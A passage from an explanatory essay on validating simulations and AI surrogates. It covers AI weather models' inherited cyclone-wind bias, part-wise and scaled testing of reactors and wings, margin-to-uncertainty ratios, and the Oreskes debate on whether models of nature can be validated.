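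Tropical cyclones show the inherited error more clearly. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the method behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the storm's position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the operational analysis. Both AI models had trained first on ERA5, whose cyclone winds are weaker still, and then on the operational analysis. Their winds remained close to ERA5's, so the extra training on the better reference had not removed the older bias.

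A local record may still fall within the range of a model's training data. A temperature that is unprecedented in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and a global model trains on data from both. This probably helps more with heat than with the strongest cyclone winds, which ERA5 underestimates everywhere. In a press release, KIT (2026), Zhang's university suggested remedies including adding simulated extreme events to the training data. That would widen the range of conditions a model is trained on, but the new examples would come from a simulator in the conditions where it has been checked against the fewest measurements.

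### Systems that nobody can test whole

Engineers can't melt a full-scale reactor core to check a simulation, and many countries no longer explode nuclear weapons. In such cases, engineers test what they can, starting with single materials and simple flows, then components, then assemblies of components. They compare the simulation with measurements at each level and hope that if it works at every level, it will work for the whole system.

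Testing parts separately misses problems that appear only when the parts are combined. In the first drag example, one turbulence model produced a patch of separated flow at the joint between the wing and the fuselage, which separate tests of the wing and fuselage would not have exposed. Similarly, the neutrino network in the star simulation did well when tested alone but crashed the full simulation within two steps.

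Engineers can also test a smaller copy of the whole reactor, but a copy rarely shrinks every process equally. Suppose a safety system floods a reactor with water from a high tank, and the test facility is a quarter of the height. Fall time is proportional to the square root of height, so the water arrives in half the time. If the facility's steel walls are as thick as the reactor's, heat still takes just as long to pass through them. The walls therefore release less of their heat before the water arrives, and the test misrepresents how the two processes interact. ASME's VVUQ 30.1 covers scaling analysis for nuclear systems, in which engineers work out which ratios between process times the facility preserves and which it distorts.

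A 1:20 model of a wing has a twentieth of the full-size wing's Reynolds number at the same speed in the same air. Raising the speed twentyfold would restore it, but the air would then flow much faster than sound. Some wind tunnels instead use very cold, pressurised nitrogen, which raises the Reynolds number without raising the Mach number.

Once engineers have an estimate and its uncertainty, they need to decide whether the design is safe. In the late 1990s, the US weapons laboratories developed a method for this called quantification of margins and uncertainties. The margin $M$ is the distance between the best estimate and the limit the system must not cross, and $U$ is the uncertainty in that distance. Engineers base the decision on the ratio $M/U$. At a ratio of 1, the uncertainty is as large as the margin, so the system could reach the limit. Studies of the nuclear stockpile have cited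 acceptable ratios between 2 and 10.

Suppose the invented wing must have a drag below 270 counts. The table gives three versions of the ratio.

| Evidence | Best estimate | $M$ | $U$ | $M/U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out simulations only | 261 | 9 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Simulator's error included, from tests of an older wing | 251 | 19 | 13 | 1.5 |
| The same, after a tunnel test of the new wing that leaves the estimate unchanged | 251 | 19 | 9 | 2.1 |

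The first row has the least evidence behind it but the largest ratio, because its $U$ includes only emulation error and is therefore small. The wing happens to pass anyway. If the simulator had put the drag 10 counts too low instead of too high, the first row would still show 3.0, but the best estimate of the real drag would be 271 counts, over the limit.

$U$ can never include an error that nobody has thought of. Some practitioners try to allow for such errors by counting how often systems unexpectedly crossed a limit in past tests. This gives a rough rate of surprises if enough similar systems have been tested. Otherwise, a precise-looking ratio can lead people to believe they have accounted for every risk.

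### Can anyone validate a model of nature?

Some philosophers and earth scientists think that engineers claim too much even when they have good data. The best-known argument for this view is *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (*Science*, 1994), by Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz. Its examples came largely from models of groundwater and rock, which governments were using to judge sites for burying nuclear waste.

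They define verifying something as establishing that it is true, and they hold that this is possible only in a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics, where everything relevant is known. A real aquifer is an open system because modellers know the rock's properties at only a few boreholes, must infer them elsewhere, and can't know every influence on the water.

When a simulation model disagrees with measurements, the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the fault lies in the equations, the inputs or the measurements. When it agrees, two errors may have cancelled, or a different model might have agreed equally well. In O'Hagan's example of a machine with friction, two values of the machine's efficiency fitted the same data perfectly but gave different predictions. It is therefore a fallacy to conclude that a model is true because it matches the measurements. A model that matches the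 past may also fail later because the system itself has changed.

Oreskes and her co-authors conclude that observations can confirm a model, which means supporting it to some degree, but can't verify or validate it, however many of them match. More matches, and more varied ones, give more support. They worry that the public hears "validated" as "proved reliable", and they think models of nature are most useful for probing ideas and finding out where more data would help.

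Engineers reply that they define validation by a model's intended use, as the NPARC Alliance does, and never meant that a validated model is true. Jakeman and colleagues add that validation establishes whether a model is acceptable for a specific purpose, not whether it is universally correct. They accept that "acceptable" is subjective and that developers have to agree on what counts as acceptable with the people who will use the result.

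This answers the objection about truth. The turbulence model behind the drag surrogate is false, since it replaces the eddies with a few fitted equations, but a manufacturer can still show that it predicts one wing's drag to within 5 counts. The objection about the future remains, because the intended use can involve conditions that no one has measured. Jakeman and colleagues concede that experiments rarely cover all conditions of use, so validation can only partly assess errors in a model's structure, and that reliable methods for estimating those errors in purely learned models still need significant research.

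The disagreement matters most when nobody can check the prediction before acting on it. The atmosphere is as open a system as an aquifer, but forecasters can compare thousands of two-day forecasts with what happened and state how often they were right. This is harder for record heat, because there are few cases to compare, and impossible for the Humboldt Glacier in 2100, because there are none. Researchers can show that the glacier model reproduced the last decade's retreat, and they can give reasons why the same processes should govern the next seventy years or so. Oreskes and her co-authors would call that confirmation, which seems a more accurate word than validation. A surrogate that matched the glacier model to four decimal places would add no evidence that the model's prediction is right.
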